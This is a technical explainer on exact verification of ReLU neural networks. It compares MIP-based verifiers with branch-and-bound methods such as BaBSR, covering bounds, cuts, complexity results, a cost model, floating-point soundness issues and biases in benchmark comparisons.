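A general solver receives a list of variables and linear constraints. The list does not show which variables form a layer, or that the values of one layer determine those of the next. A specialised verifier can run the network on any input and immediately get a valid assignment of every variable. A general solver has to search for such an assignment using heuristics, and Anderson and colleagues report that Gurobi did not reliably find one on a larger classifier.

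The solver also has no equivalent of the backward pass, which bounds a neuron through several layers at once. It can tighten the bounds on variables using one constraint at a time, much as interval arithmetic does, but this loses the dependencies between neurons.

The bounds l and u are coefficients in the encoding, so it matters whether the solver updates them after a split. In the three-neuron network, splitting h1 gained nothing while the bounds of h3 stayed at −1 and 1. The same happens if a MIP solver sets δ1 = 1 but keeps l = −1 in the constraints on h3. The solver cannot fix δ3 by logic either, because the input x = 0 is compatible with both phases.

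Recomputing every intermediate bound with linear programs would avoid this problem, but it would be slow. Bunel and colleagues timed both options on part of their aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, which uses a network with 300 ReLUs. MIPplanet, which does not change its encoding after a split, averaged about 0.02 seconds per subproblem. A branch-and-bound method that split ReLUs and rebuilt all its bounds took 1.69 seconds, so it could search only a much smaller tree. BaBSR compromises between the two with fast updates that cover only later layers.

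### Bounds before the search

Since the solver may keep l and u for the whole search, MIP verifiers put much of their effort into computing them beforehand. MIPVerify uses progressive tightening, which starts by bounding a neuron's input with interval arithmetic. If those bounds show the neuron is stable, MIPVerify stops, because tighter bounds would not change the encoding. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the upper bound and, if the neuron could still be unstable, another for the lower bound. Interval arithmetic is already exact in the first layer, because the inputs vary independently.

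Tjeng and colleagues tested three features of this procedure by removing them one at a time, on a robustly trained digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The table gives means per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MIP | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
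| Bounds valid for all images, not just the region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.00% |

The third version computes most of its bounds once, which took a further 3,593 seconds, and reuses them for every image. These bounds are too loose for any particular image, so the solver branches far more.

The last version replaces l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Several earlier MIP verifiers used this encoding. It is still correct for δ = 0 and δ = 1, but its relaxation is looser. With l = −1 and u = 4, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.8 at z = 0, while the relaxation with M = 4 allows up to 2. The same loose constraints enter the linear programs that bound later layers, which is presumably why computing the bounds became so slow.

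The full version's solving time of 0.08 seconds is little guide to Gurobi's search, because over 95% of the images on this network needed no branching and the bounds alone decided the result. On other networks, a small share of the images needed far more branching. For a classifier of the same size trained against attacks, the median number of subproblems was again zero, but the mean was 750 and 1% of the images needed more than 20,000. An average over a benchmark where few images need branching mostly measures how well a verifier computes its initial bounds, whereas the comparison with BaBSR on hard properties depends on the images that need many subproblems.

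MIPplanet, the baseline in that comparison, differs from MIPVerify in several ways. In an appendix, Bunel and colleagues list the variants they tried on small networks. One computes its bounds by interval arithmetic, and the others solve linear programs over the triangle relaxation, layer by layer. The variants also differ in whether they test feasibility or minimise the output. A feasibility version adds the constraint y ≤ 0 and searches for any solution, while a minimisation version searches for the lowest y and stops as soon as it finds a negative value. Bunel and colleagues report that minimisation works better in practice, and MIPplanet uses it. This is probably because the solver can use the objective value to judge which subproblems are closest to a violation and how much each split helped.

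On the two convolutional networks, solving linear programs for every neuron would have taken too long, so Bunel and colleagues gave MIPplanet the same initial intermediate bounds as BaBSR, computed by the faster methods. This makes the comparison fairer, since neither method starts with a tighter relaxation. However, these bounds were looser than those MIPVerify would have computed, so MIPplanet's times are not the best that a MIP verifier could achieve. Later verifiers tighten bounds with partial MIP, which gives a 0-1 variable to only some of the unstable ReLUs.

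### Tighter constraints on one neuron

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its input z. But z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and a relaxation that uses those values separately can be tighter.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), where x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds on z are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is −0.5 and the triangle relaxation allows h = 0.25. The inequality h ≤ x2/2 rules this out, since it forces h = 0 when x2 = 0. It is valid for every input in the square because it holds at the four corners, and the ReLU of a linear function never exceeds the values interpolated from the corners.

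The error can be large for a neuron with many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half are 1 and half are −1, the sum is 0, and the tightest relaxation allows only h = 0. The triangle, with l = −100 and u = 100, allows h to be as large as 50.

Their formulation removes this error with one inequality for each subset I of the neuron's inputs. Let w_i be the weight of input x_i and b the bias, and let L_i and U_i be the ends of the input's range at which w_i x_i is smallest and largest. Then

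h ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i U_i)δ.

Choosing all the inputs recovers h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), and choosing none recovers h ≤ uδ. The other subsets give new inequalities. Anderson and colleagues prove that the inequalities from all the subsets, together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the limits on the inputs, give the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron.

A neuron with 100 inputs has 2^100 such inequalities, far too many to write down. But the solver can find the one that the current relaxed solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs. For each input, it compares w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − δ)) with w_i U_i δ and puts the input in I if the first is smaller. The solver can therefore start with the big-M encoding and add the inequalities as cuts when it needs them.

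On the 692-ReLU network, replacing Gurobi's own cuts with the new cuts reduced the typical time from 1,233 to 174 seconds. On a version trained to have small weights, the time fell from 435 to 9 seconds, and the new cuts were fastest on all 100 problems. An alternative formulation gets an equally tight relaxation by giving every neuron its own copy of its inputs. With this formulation, the solver took 890 seconds on the first network, and on a larger classifier it could not solve even the first linear program within half an hour.

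For that larger classifier, Anderson and colleagues compared only the bounds before branching. The problem was to maximise a wrong label's lead over the correct one, so a proof of robustness needed an upper bound below zero. The plain relaxation gave a typical bound of 302 in 3 seconds. The new cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds, while Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 but took 613 seconds. All three bounds are far too high to prove robustness.

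The formulation is tightest for each neuron separately, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it is not necessarily tightest for the whole network. In the three-neuron network, every neuron has a single input, so the only subsets of inputs are the empty set and the full set, and the new inequalities add nothing. The bound of −0.25 comes from treating h1 and h3 independently, which no relaxation of a single neuron can fix.

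Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) offer a range of intermediate options in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and compute the tightest relaxation in terms of those groups. Using one group per input gives the full single-neuron relaxation, while using fewer groups gives a smaller but looser problem. They report that the smaller versions outperform existing formulations.

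### How exact is an exact answer?

The big-M encoding is exact only if the solver's arithmetic is exact. Gurobi rounds its floating-point calculations and accepts small constraint violations. If it treats δ = 0.00001 as zero and u is 1,000, the constraint h ≤ uδ lets a blocked neuron output 0.01. Smaller intermediate bounds reduce this error and tighten the relaxation.

Bunel and colleagues check counterexamples by running the network on them, which makes false ones easy to catch. Their simplest baseline, which gives Gurobi the ReLU equations without the big-M encoding, returned several false counterexamples on a small collision-detection network. A false proof is harder to detect because there is no input to test.

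In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find false robustness proofs produced by MIPVerify. They took an image that the verifier had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded, which made the margin almost zero. They then used the verifier to find the allowed input closest to being misclassified, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the real network misclassified it.

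They tried this in 320 cases, using 32 images for each of two networks and five ways of computing the convolutions. In 82 cases, they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as true. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. The five implementations round differently, so an input can be a counterexample for one and not for another, even with the same weights.

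Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images with tiny margins, so their result does not estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary benchmarks. But tiny margins can also make true properties hard to prove, so the answers that take longest to obtain may be among the least reliable. Looser methods are partly protected from such errors. CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier without branching, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

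In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) likewise designed networks to exploit rounding. BaBSR also uses Gurobi for its linear programs, so it may also be vulnerable to rounding errors in the solver.

The simplest remedy for rounding error is to verify a slightly larger ε or require a margin above some threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, since a malicious designer can rescale a network's outputs to make the rounding error arbitrarily large. Exact rational arithmetic would remove the solver's errors, but it would probably be slow, and the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. A more practical option is to round every bound in the safe direction and allow for the network's own rounding, though the proof then holds only for one implementation of the network.

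Another option is to change the network so that every activation is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight is a multiple of another. Each exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the error in computing a sum stays below half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value, so the verifier and the network compute the same value.

Verifying the program that runs the network, with its actual floating-point operations, is much harder for current tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without extra models of the mathematical library functions, the verifier ESBMC decided 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC decided 371 correctly but got 121 wrong.

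## What theory says about search size and solving time

Solving time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time each one takes, plus any work done before the search. BaBSR and a MIP solver can start from the same relaxation and split on the same ReLU phases, so one needs fewer subproblems only if it chooses better splits or raises the bound in some other way. Several theorems limit how much either can save, though most concern integer programs in general.

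### The worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, a group of three variables or negated variables, has at least one true entry. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, a negated variable becomes 1 − x, and a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

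1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The clause values therefore add up to the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has been solved. Extra ReLUs force each input close to 0 or 1. (The condition printed for this step, that ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) lies between 0 and a small constant t, holds for every x in the range. Requiring the sum to be at least t/2 repairs it.)

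NP-completeness also requires that counterexamples be easy to check, so whenever one exists, there must be one with a reasonably short description. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the bound on its size that the original argument lacked. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that a property holds, is co-NP-complete. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but no comparably short certificate is known in general for properties that hold.

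Verification remains hard even for very restricted networks. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that it is hard even with two layers and a single output, for an input region of any shape that has an interior. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove NP-completeness for deep networks with one input and only four neurons per layer. Splitting the input region is therefore not guaranteed to work even when there are few inputs. Verification is easy at width 1, and its complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still unknown when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

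With N unstable ReLUs, both methods may have to search up to 2^N combinations of phases, so worst-case analysis gives no reason to prefer either. Katz and colleagues saw exponential growth in practice with general logic solvers, and similar growth with mixed-integer encodings.

### A simple cost model

A rough model shows how one method could be faster on easy properties and the other on hard ones. Suppose a property is true but the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −g, so the search has to raise the bound by g. If every split raises it by d in both children, the search needs about g/d levels and ends with about 2^(g/d) leaves.

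Suppose the specialised method takes 0.17 seconds per leaf, the time Bunel and colleagues report for one linear program on their smaller convolutional network, and has d = 0.10. Suppose the MIP solver spends 100 seconds on set-up, including presolve and cuts, and then also takes 0.17 seconds per leaf, but has d = 0.12 because the cuts make each split more effective. All the numbers except the 0.17 seconds are invented for illustration.

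| Shortfall g | Specialised method | MIP solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 leaves, 44 s | 102 leaves, 117 s |
| 0.98 | 891 leaves, about 150 s | 287 leaves, about 150 s |
| 1.5 | 32,768 leaves, 5,570 s | 5,793 leaves, 1,080 s |

Set-up time determines which method is faster on easy problems. It hardly matters on hard ones, where a 20% advantage in d makes a method five times faster. The difficulty at which one method overtakes the other depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

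| Change to the model | Where the methods cross |
|---|---|
| d = 0.10 for both | Never: the MIP solver is always 100 s slower |
| d = 0.10 for both, but the MIP solver takes 0.10 s per leaf | g ≈ 1.05, after about 240 s |
| No set-up time | No crossing: the MIP solver is always ahead |
| The MIP solver takes 1.7 s per leaf | g ≈ 2.0, after about 47 hours |
| Both take 2 s per leaf | g ≈ 0.66, after about 190 s |

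The two solving times can therefore cross only if the method with a fixed overhead also has an advantage in the search. The ratio of the times levels off if that advantage is only in seconds per leaf, but keeps growing if it is in d.

The last row shows that if both methods slow down equally, the crossing comes earlier, because the fixed 100 seconds of set-up time matter less. Slower linear programs alone therefore don't explain why Bunel and colleagues found no crossing on their larger network, where a linear program takes more than 2 seconds. If the set-up time grows in the same proportion, the crossing returns to g ≈ 0.98 but takes about 29 minutes to reach. With a one-hour limit, the MIP solver would then finish first only for g between 0.98 and 1.23, whereas on the smaller network the range would extend to 1.72. A benchmark could easily contain few properties in the narrower range. The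 MIP solver might also slow down more per leaf than the specialised method, or lose its advantage in d.

Fast bound propagation has an even larger effect. β-CROWN processed about 2,200 subproblems per second on the Base network. If the specialised method ran at that speed and the other numbers stayed the same, the MIP solver would take about 39,000 years to catch up. Its modest advantage in d is too small to make up for such a large difference in speed, but a much larger one would be enough. If cuts doubled d to 0.20, the MIP solver would catch up in under four minutes.

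The model treats the time per leaf as constant, which is a fair approximation because *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) observes that the number of subproblems often predicts total bounding time well. A constant d is less realistic. De Palma and colleagues found that splits gain less deeper in the tree, which makes the tree grow faster than the model predicts. Recomputing the intermediate bounds after each split has the opposite effect, because the search does not have to branch on ReLUs that turn out to be stable, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. This raises d but also the time per leaf. The model also ignores false properties, for which the search can find a counterexample and stop at any point.

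Even so, it explains why longer time limits help so little. Doubling the limit doubles the number of leaves, which adds one level to the tree and extends the reachable g by only d. Liao and colleagues make the same argument for partial MIP, noting that the number of branches a search needs grows exponentially while the number it can process grows only linearly with time. A partial encoding is exponential only in its few 0-1 variables, but its answer is inexact.

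### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

The shortfall g is the error of the first relaxation minus the property's margin, so a tighter first relaxation would make the search tree smaller. But Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for fixed intermediate bounds, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own input can be tighter than the triangle relaxation.

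The limit also covers dual methods that keep the exact ReLU. These methods drop the equations that connect the layers and add weighted penalty terms to the objective for violating them. For any fixed weights, the remaining problem is to minimise a linear function over each ReLU's graph separately. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. For a ReLU's graph that region is the triangle, so keeping the exact ReLU does not give a tighter bound.

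Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly and test how much precision the faster methods lost. The exact solutions certified only slightly larger perturbations than Wong and Kolter's quick bound, and the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than what the exact solutions certified. Some of that gap may come from counterexamples that the attack missed, but comparisons with exact MIP answers showed that a substantial part comes from the relaxation itself.

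This theorem applies directly to every subproblem in a ReLU verification search, including the first. Splitting avoids this limit because each child has its own relaxation, and the two regions together can exclude points that any single convex region would have to contain. This is how splitting h3 completed the proof for the three-neuron network.

A tighter relaxation can also avoid the limit without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this with relaxations like those behind Anderson and colleagues' cuts. These relaxations still treat one neuron at a time, so the name "single-neuron limit" is slightly misleading. But the three-neuron network needs a constraint that connects two neurons, such as h3 ≤ h1, which holds because both equal ReLU(x). Adding it gives y ≥ h2 + 0.25 ≥ 0.25, which completes the proof with no splits.

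### When one cut replaces many splits

Combining m copies of that network shows how much such a constraint can save. Each copy has its own input x between −1 and 1, and the output is the sum of h1 + h2 − h3 over all copies. The property to verify is that the output exceeds −0.25, which holds because the true minimum is 0.

The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 for each copy. Splitting h3 raises that copy's bound to 0 in both children but leaves the others unchanged, so a subproblem's total bound can be high enough only if the search has split a ReLU in every copy. The search also can't discard any subproblem as empty, because x = 0 is compatible with both phases of every ReLU. Every leaf is therefore at least m levels deep, and the tree has at least 2^m leaves whatever the branching rule. With 20 copies, the tree has over a million leaves, which would take about two days at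 0.17 seconds each.

Adding h3 ≤ h1 to each copy proves the property with 20 cuts and no splits. A solver can derive the cut from a single split: if h3 blocks, then h3 = 0 ≤ h1, and if it passes, then h3 = x ≤ h1. The inequality holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. Branching has to repeat this two-case argument in every part of the tree, while a cut records the result once. (A verifier that noticed the copies were independent could solve them one at a time, but the layers of a trained network usually mix their neurons.)

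*Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020) proves the same contrast for a standard integer program. The task is to choose as many corners as possible from m separate triangles without choosing two that share an edge. The relaxation allows half of each corner to be chosen, which gives 1.5 per triangle when the true maximum is 1. Adding one cut per triangle, m in total, corrects this, while any proof by branching on single variables has at least 2^(m+1) − 2 nodes. The paper also proves that when all the variables are 0 or 1, cuts derived from single-variable splits never need more steps than branching on those variables.

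That second theorem does not cover ReLU encodings, which also contain continuous variables. Basu and colleagues give problems outside the pure 0-1 setting that branching solves in a few steps but that no finite number of such cuts can solve.

Commercial solvers combine branch-and-bound with cutting planes. The sequel, *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization – II* (2020), proves that a combination can be exponentially better than either method alone, provided that the cuts and the splits have sufficiently different effects. This theorem does allow continuous variables, but it shows only that such problems exist, not that they include verifying trained networks.

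All these results also count the steps in the best possible proof and exclude the time a solver spends looking for it. Useful cuts may contain many variables, which slows down every later linear program. The sequel gives a problem with n variables that branching solves in about n steps, but where a cut helps only if it contains more than about half of the variables. In the cost model, such cuts would increase both d and the time per leaf.

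*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a method that runs a MIP solver with branching turned off, only to generate cuts, which a specialised verifier then adds to its own bounds. The solver often cannot verify large networks by itself, but it quickly finds useful cuts on them, which is a practical reason to take the theory seriously.

### How much a better branching rule can save

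Choosing better splits is the other way to shrink the tree, but for some integer programs even the best splits are not enough. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) shows that some packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems need exponentially large trees even when splits can use any whole-number combination of variables, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 3 or x1 + x2 ≥ 4. For another family of problems, the trees remain exponentially large with high probability after random noise changes the coefficients, so the difficulty does not depend on their exact values.

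These are pure integer programs, and the packing and covering examples have exponentially many constraints, whereas a ReLU encoding has only four per neuron. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (Dey and Shah, 2021) comes closer to the ReLU case. Lot-sizing means deciding when to run production and how much to make, so, like a ReLU encoding, it combines 0-1 variables with continuous ones. It can also require an exponentially large tree. These results are only suggestive for networks. The copied three-neuron network is a more direct example, though an artificial one.

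In *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) study how close a practical rule comes to the best tree. The rule, strong branching, bounds both children of every candidate before choosing one. One problem they analyze is vertex cover, which is to find the fewest points of a graph that touch every edge. If the relaxation falls short of the true answer by g, strong branching needs at most about 2^(2g + 2) nodes, plus a term proportional to the number of points. This bound has the same form as the cost model, with d = 1/2. On graphs made of separate triangles, no branching rule can do much better.

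They also computed the smallest possible trees for several kinds of small integer program, including lot-sizing, and strong branching produced trees at most twice that size. If networks behave similarly, better branching choices would save little over a rule that imitates strong branching well, and larger savings would have to come from tighter bounds or cuts.

Strong branching must combine the gains in a split's two children into one score, and a common method is to multiply them. The tree-growth model suggests why this works. If every split gains 0.05 in one child and 0.20 in the other, the tree grows about as fast as if both children gained 0.11. The product score treats such a split as if both gained 0.10, which is close. BaBSR scores a split using only the smaller of its two estimated changes, and FSB uses only the worse child, so both may undervalue splits with uneven gains.

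Strong branching can also fail badly. Dey and colleagues construct problems for which any rule that branches only on fractional variables needs an exponentially larger tree than a rule that sometimes branches on a variable whose relaxed value is already an integer. MIP solvers normally branch only on fractional variables. BaBSR scores every unstable ReLU, so it could in principle find such splits, but its score is not designed to recognise them.

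## Comparisons on one network at many perturbation sizes

Test sets for verifiers often get harder by using larger networks, which also slow down every linear program. Bunel and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping the network fixed and varying the perturbation size, epsilon. They did this for two handwritten-digit classifiers, and the crossover between BaBSR and MIPplanet comes from the results on the smaller one.

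### Two digit classifiers

Both networks take 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a fully connected hidden layer and ten outputs. The full network comes from Wong and Kolter's work on robust training. The reduced network has the same structure but fewer neurons.

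| | Reduced network | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the convolutional layers | 784 + 392 | 3,136 + 1,568 |
| ReLUs in the fully connected layer | 50 | 100 |
| Total ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Properties | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Epsilon | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Time per linear program | 0.17 s | over 2 s, or over 5 s |

The last entry has two figures because Bunel and colleagues give the lower one when describing the data and the higher one when discussing the results. At two linear programs per split, an hour allows about 10,600 splits on the reduced network, but at most 900 on the full one, or 360 if each program takes 5 seconds. With so few splits, results on the full network depend mostly on the speed of the linear-programming solver, while the reduced network allows enough splits for the branching rule to make a difference.

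Each property pairs a randomly chosen test image with one of seven epsilon values for the network. For the reduced network, these are 0.11, 0.115, 0.12, 0.125, 0.127, 0.13 and 0.14. The full network is more robust, so its values are larger, and the two ranges meet only at 0.14. The experiment therefore compares two methods on each network, and provides little evidence about how the networks compare at the same epsilon.

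Each run was limited to one desktop processor core, 20 GB of memory and one hour. BaBSR and MIPplanet started from the same intermediate bounds, and both used Gurobi. BaBSR kept a single Gurobi model per property and changed only the constraints that a split affected, which takes less computation than building a new program for each subproblem. Differences in solving time should therefore come mainly from the choice of splits, BaBSR's updates to the intermediate bounds, and Gurobi's extra techniques such as cuts.

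The two methods encode the output differently. To cover all nine wrong labels at once, MIPplanet assigns a 0-1 variable to the difference between each wrong label's score and the correct label's score, and requires exactly one variable to equal 1, which marks the largest difference. BaBSR computes the maximum in pairs, using max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, which adds eight ReLUs that it may have to split. Bunel and colleagues chose this encoding because it ran faster than handling the maximum directly. Eight extra ReLUs among more than a thousand probably matter little, though they are right next to the output, where a split can have a large effect.

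### Which methods qualified

Running every verifier on 2,200 properties would have taken too long, so Bunel and colleagues first tried them on simple properties, which MIPplanet solved within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none of these in that time. BaBSB, which splits inputs, solved a few. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, did about as well as MIPplanet or better, and they went on to the full test.

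The reluBaB method failed even though it has the tightest bounds of the group. It recomputes every intermediate bound with linear programs after each split, which left it no time to search on these networks. Bunel and colleagues conclude that when computing time is limited, a good branching rule may help more than a tighter relaxation.

BaBSR performed better than MIPplanet on these simple properties, even though the group included only properties that MIPplanet had solved quickly. Because this selection favoured MIPplanet, it is unlikely to explain BaBSR's advantage.

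### The crossover

On the reduced network, BaBSR was far ahead of MIPplanet on easy properties, but its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest ones. On the full network, BaBSR was well ahead at every difficulty level.

These results are plotted as the number of properties solved against time, so a "hard" property here is one that was solved late. Each curve orders the properties by its own method's solving times, which avoids the bias of ordering both curves by one method's times. MIPplanet's narrow win means it had solved slightly more properties than BaBSR by the end of the hour. The curves combine all seven values of epsilon and mix true properties with false ones, so the win could come from proofs that need a large tree or from counterexamples that BaBSR was slow to find.

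The running time of a MIP solver can change a lot with arbitrary choices such as its random seed. Averaging over 1,200 properties removes much of this noise, but perhaps not enough to show which method is ahead when the curves nearly touch. The shrinking of BaBSR's lead is a larger effect and a safer finding than the reversal.

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* gives some support to both halves of the result. In it, Lu and Kumar, two of the same researchers, returned to MNIST networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. MIPplanet won on the smaller network but timed out on 99% of the properties on the larger one. The win is a stronger result for MIPplanet than its earlier narrow lead on the hardest properties. A harder mix of properties would explain the difference, because BaBSR had gained most of its advantage on the easy ones.

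### What ERAN adds

ERAN mainly uses abstract interpretation, which passes a simplified description of all the possible values through the network layer by layer. Its complete mode, like MIPplanet, ends by solving a MIP. Bunel and colleagues ran it with the RefinePoly setting, which spends more time on intermediate bounds and may tighten them. They set a limit of 10 seconds on the MIPs it solves along the way.

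On the reduced network, ERAN did worse than both BaBSR and MIPplanet. On the full network, it beat MIPplanet but not BaBSR. Bunel and colleagues suggest that ERAN's intermediate bounds could explain the change. Computing better bounds may take more time than it saves on a smaller network, because Gurobi can get through the search without them. On the larger network each subproblem takes much longer, so avoiding some of them saves more time.

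If this is right, part of MIPplanet's poor performance on the full network comes from the loose bounds it was given. Both methods started from these bounds, which favored BaBSR because it tightens some of them after every split, while MIPplanet relies on the initial ones throughout. But ERAN differs from MIPplanet in its relaxations as well as its bounds, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the bounds.

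### Why BaBSR might fall behind

Bunel and colleagues conjecture that after a certain number of splits, the rough estimates in BaBSR's branching score no longer represent what the remaining splits would gain, so BaBSR splits ReLUs that barely raise the bound.

The way BaBSR computes the score makes this plausible. BaBSR splits the ReLUs with the highest scores first, so deep in the tree it must choose among ReLUs with low scores. The score leaves out effects on earlier layers, and these are then large compared with the effects it includes. The score may also become a less accurate guide to the children's bounds, which a linear program computes. The linear program includes every earlier split as a constraint, but the backward pass that computes the score accounts for those splits only through fixed slopes and updated bounds.

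The results on the full network fit the conjecture. Bunel and colleagues note that the time limit allows at most a tenth as many branches there as on the reduced network, so the score probably stayed useful for the whole hour. BaBSR would then never have reached the late stage where it could fall behind, and it did lead throughout.

But the same result would follow if the score were equally good at every depth. In the previous section's model, a longer set-up or a MIP search that slows down more than BaBSR is enough to delay the crossover. The 99% timeout rate that Lu and Kumar report for MIPplanet at 4,804 ReLUs suggests that it could solve almost nothing on networks of this size, and so would trail BaBSR whether or not the quality of BaBSR's score varied with depth.

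The narrowing on the reduced network has a second possible cause. If Gurobi ranks splits by the gains it has recorded, as MIP solvers commonly do, its choices may improve during a long search while BaBSR's get no better or worse. Curves of solved properties can't show whether the narrowing comes from this or from BaBSR's score getting worse.

A direct test would measure how much each split raises the bound at different depths and compare this with the best split available at that depth. Longer runs on the full network would also help. BaBSR would need about 12 hours there, at 2 seconds per linear program, to solve as many programs as it can in an hour on the reduced network, or 29 hours at 5 seconds each. If MIPplanet began to catch up at around the same number of splits, the conjecture would be much better supported. If the gap stayed as wide, some other difference between the two networks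 would have to explain it.

### The same contest on colour photographs

Lu and Kumar also compared BaBSR and MIPplanet with their own branching rule, which a neural network learns by imitating strong branching, on a CIFAR-10 network called Base. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, between the two digit classifiers in size. The time limit was again an hour, and timeouts count as 3,600 seconds in the averages.

| Set | Properties | BaBSR, mean time | MIPplanet, mean time | BaBSR timeouts | MIPplanet timeouts |
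|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 467 | 545 s | 1,499 s | 0% | about 17% |
| Medium | 773 | 1,370 s | 2,241 s | 0% | about 43% |
| Hard | 426 | 3,128 s | 2,251 s | 41.3% | 46.2% |

These results appear to repeat the MNIST crossover much more clearly. BaBSR is nearly three times as fast as MIPplanet on the easy set, and its lead narrows on the medium set. On the hard set, MIPplanet is almost 15 minutes faster per property.

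However, BaBSR's own running time defines the three sets, as confirmed in the paper's code repository, oval-group's *GNN branching*. BaBSR's mean therefore has to be below 800 seconds on the easy set and above 2,400 on the hard set, regardless of how good the method is, while MIPplanet's mean is not constrained in this way.

Sorting properties by one verifier's time can by itself make two equally good verifiers look very different. Suppose each verifier takes 400, 1,600 or 3,000 seconds on a property, with equal probability and independently of the other. Sorting by the first verifier's time gives three groups, in which it takes 400, 1,600 and 3,000 seconds. The second verifier averages 1,667 seconds in every group. It therefore seems much slower on easy properties and more than 20 minutes faster on hard ones, although the properties don't differ in difficulty.

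### How much of the crossover is left?

The real figures lie between this example and a genuine difference in difficulty. On the properties that MIPplanet solved, its mean time was about 1,080 seconds in the easy set, 1,220 in the medium set and 1,090 in the hard set, so its speed hardly follows BaBSR's difficulty scale. These averages leave out the properties on which it ran out of time. Its timeout rate rises steeply from the easy set to the medium one, so the properties that are easy for one method are, to some extent, easy for the other. From medium to hard, however, the timeout rate rises only from about 43% to 46.2%, and the overall mean time from 2,241 to 2,251 seconds.

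The hard properties were barely harder than the medium ones for MIPplanet. It overtook BaBSR on the hard set because BaBSR's mean more than doubled, and most of that increase was guaranteed by how the sets were defined.

On the hard set, BaBSR solved about 250 properties within the hour and MIPplanet about 229. BaBSR still has the worse mean time because, by the set's definition, it needed at least 2,400 seconds for every hard property it solved. The properties MIPplanet solved took it 1,090 seconds on average, so it must have finished more than half of them by 2,400 seconds. A plot of properties solved against time would show MIPplanet ahead for most of the hour and BaBSR overtaking it near the end. On the reduced MNIST network, MIPplanet overtook BaBSR.

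If the hard properties are instead defined as those MIPplanet left undecided, BaBSR comes out ahead. MIPplanet left roughly 600 of the 1,666 properties across the three sets undecided. About 410 of these are in the easy and medium sets, where BaBSR solved everything, so BaBSR solved at least two thirds of the properties that MIPplanet did not. This comparison is just as biased as the original, but in BaBSR's favour, so it does not show that BaBSR is better on hard properties.

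Pooling the three sets removes the sorting. BaBSR then averages about 1,590 seconds and times out on 11% of the properties, while MIPplanet averages about 2,040 seconds and times out on 36%. This is the fairest summary that the published averages allow, and it favours BaBSR, but it doesn't show how the verifiers compare as difficulty changes. Other researchers could regroup the earlier results by epsilon or by a third verifier's time without repeating the experiments, because oval-group has released them with the properties.

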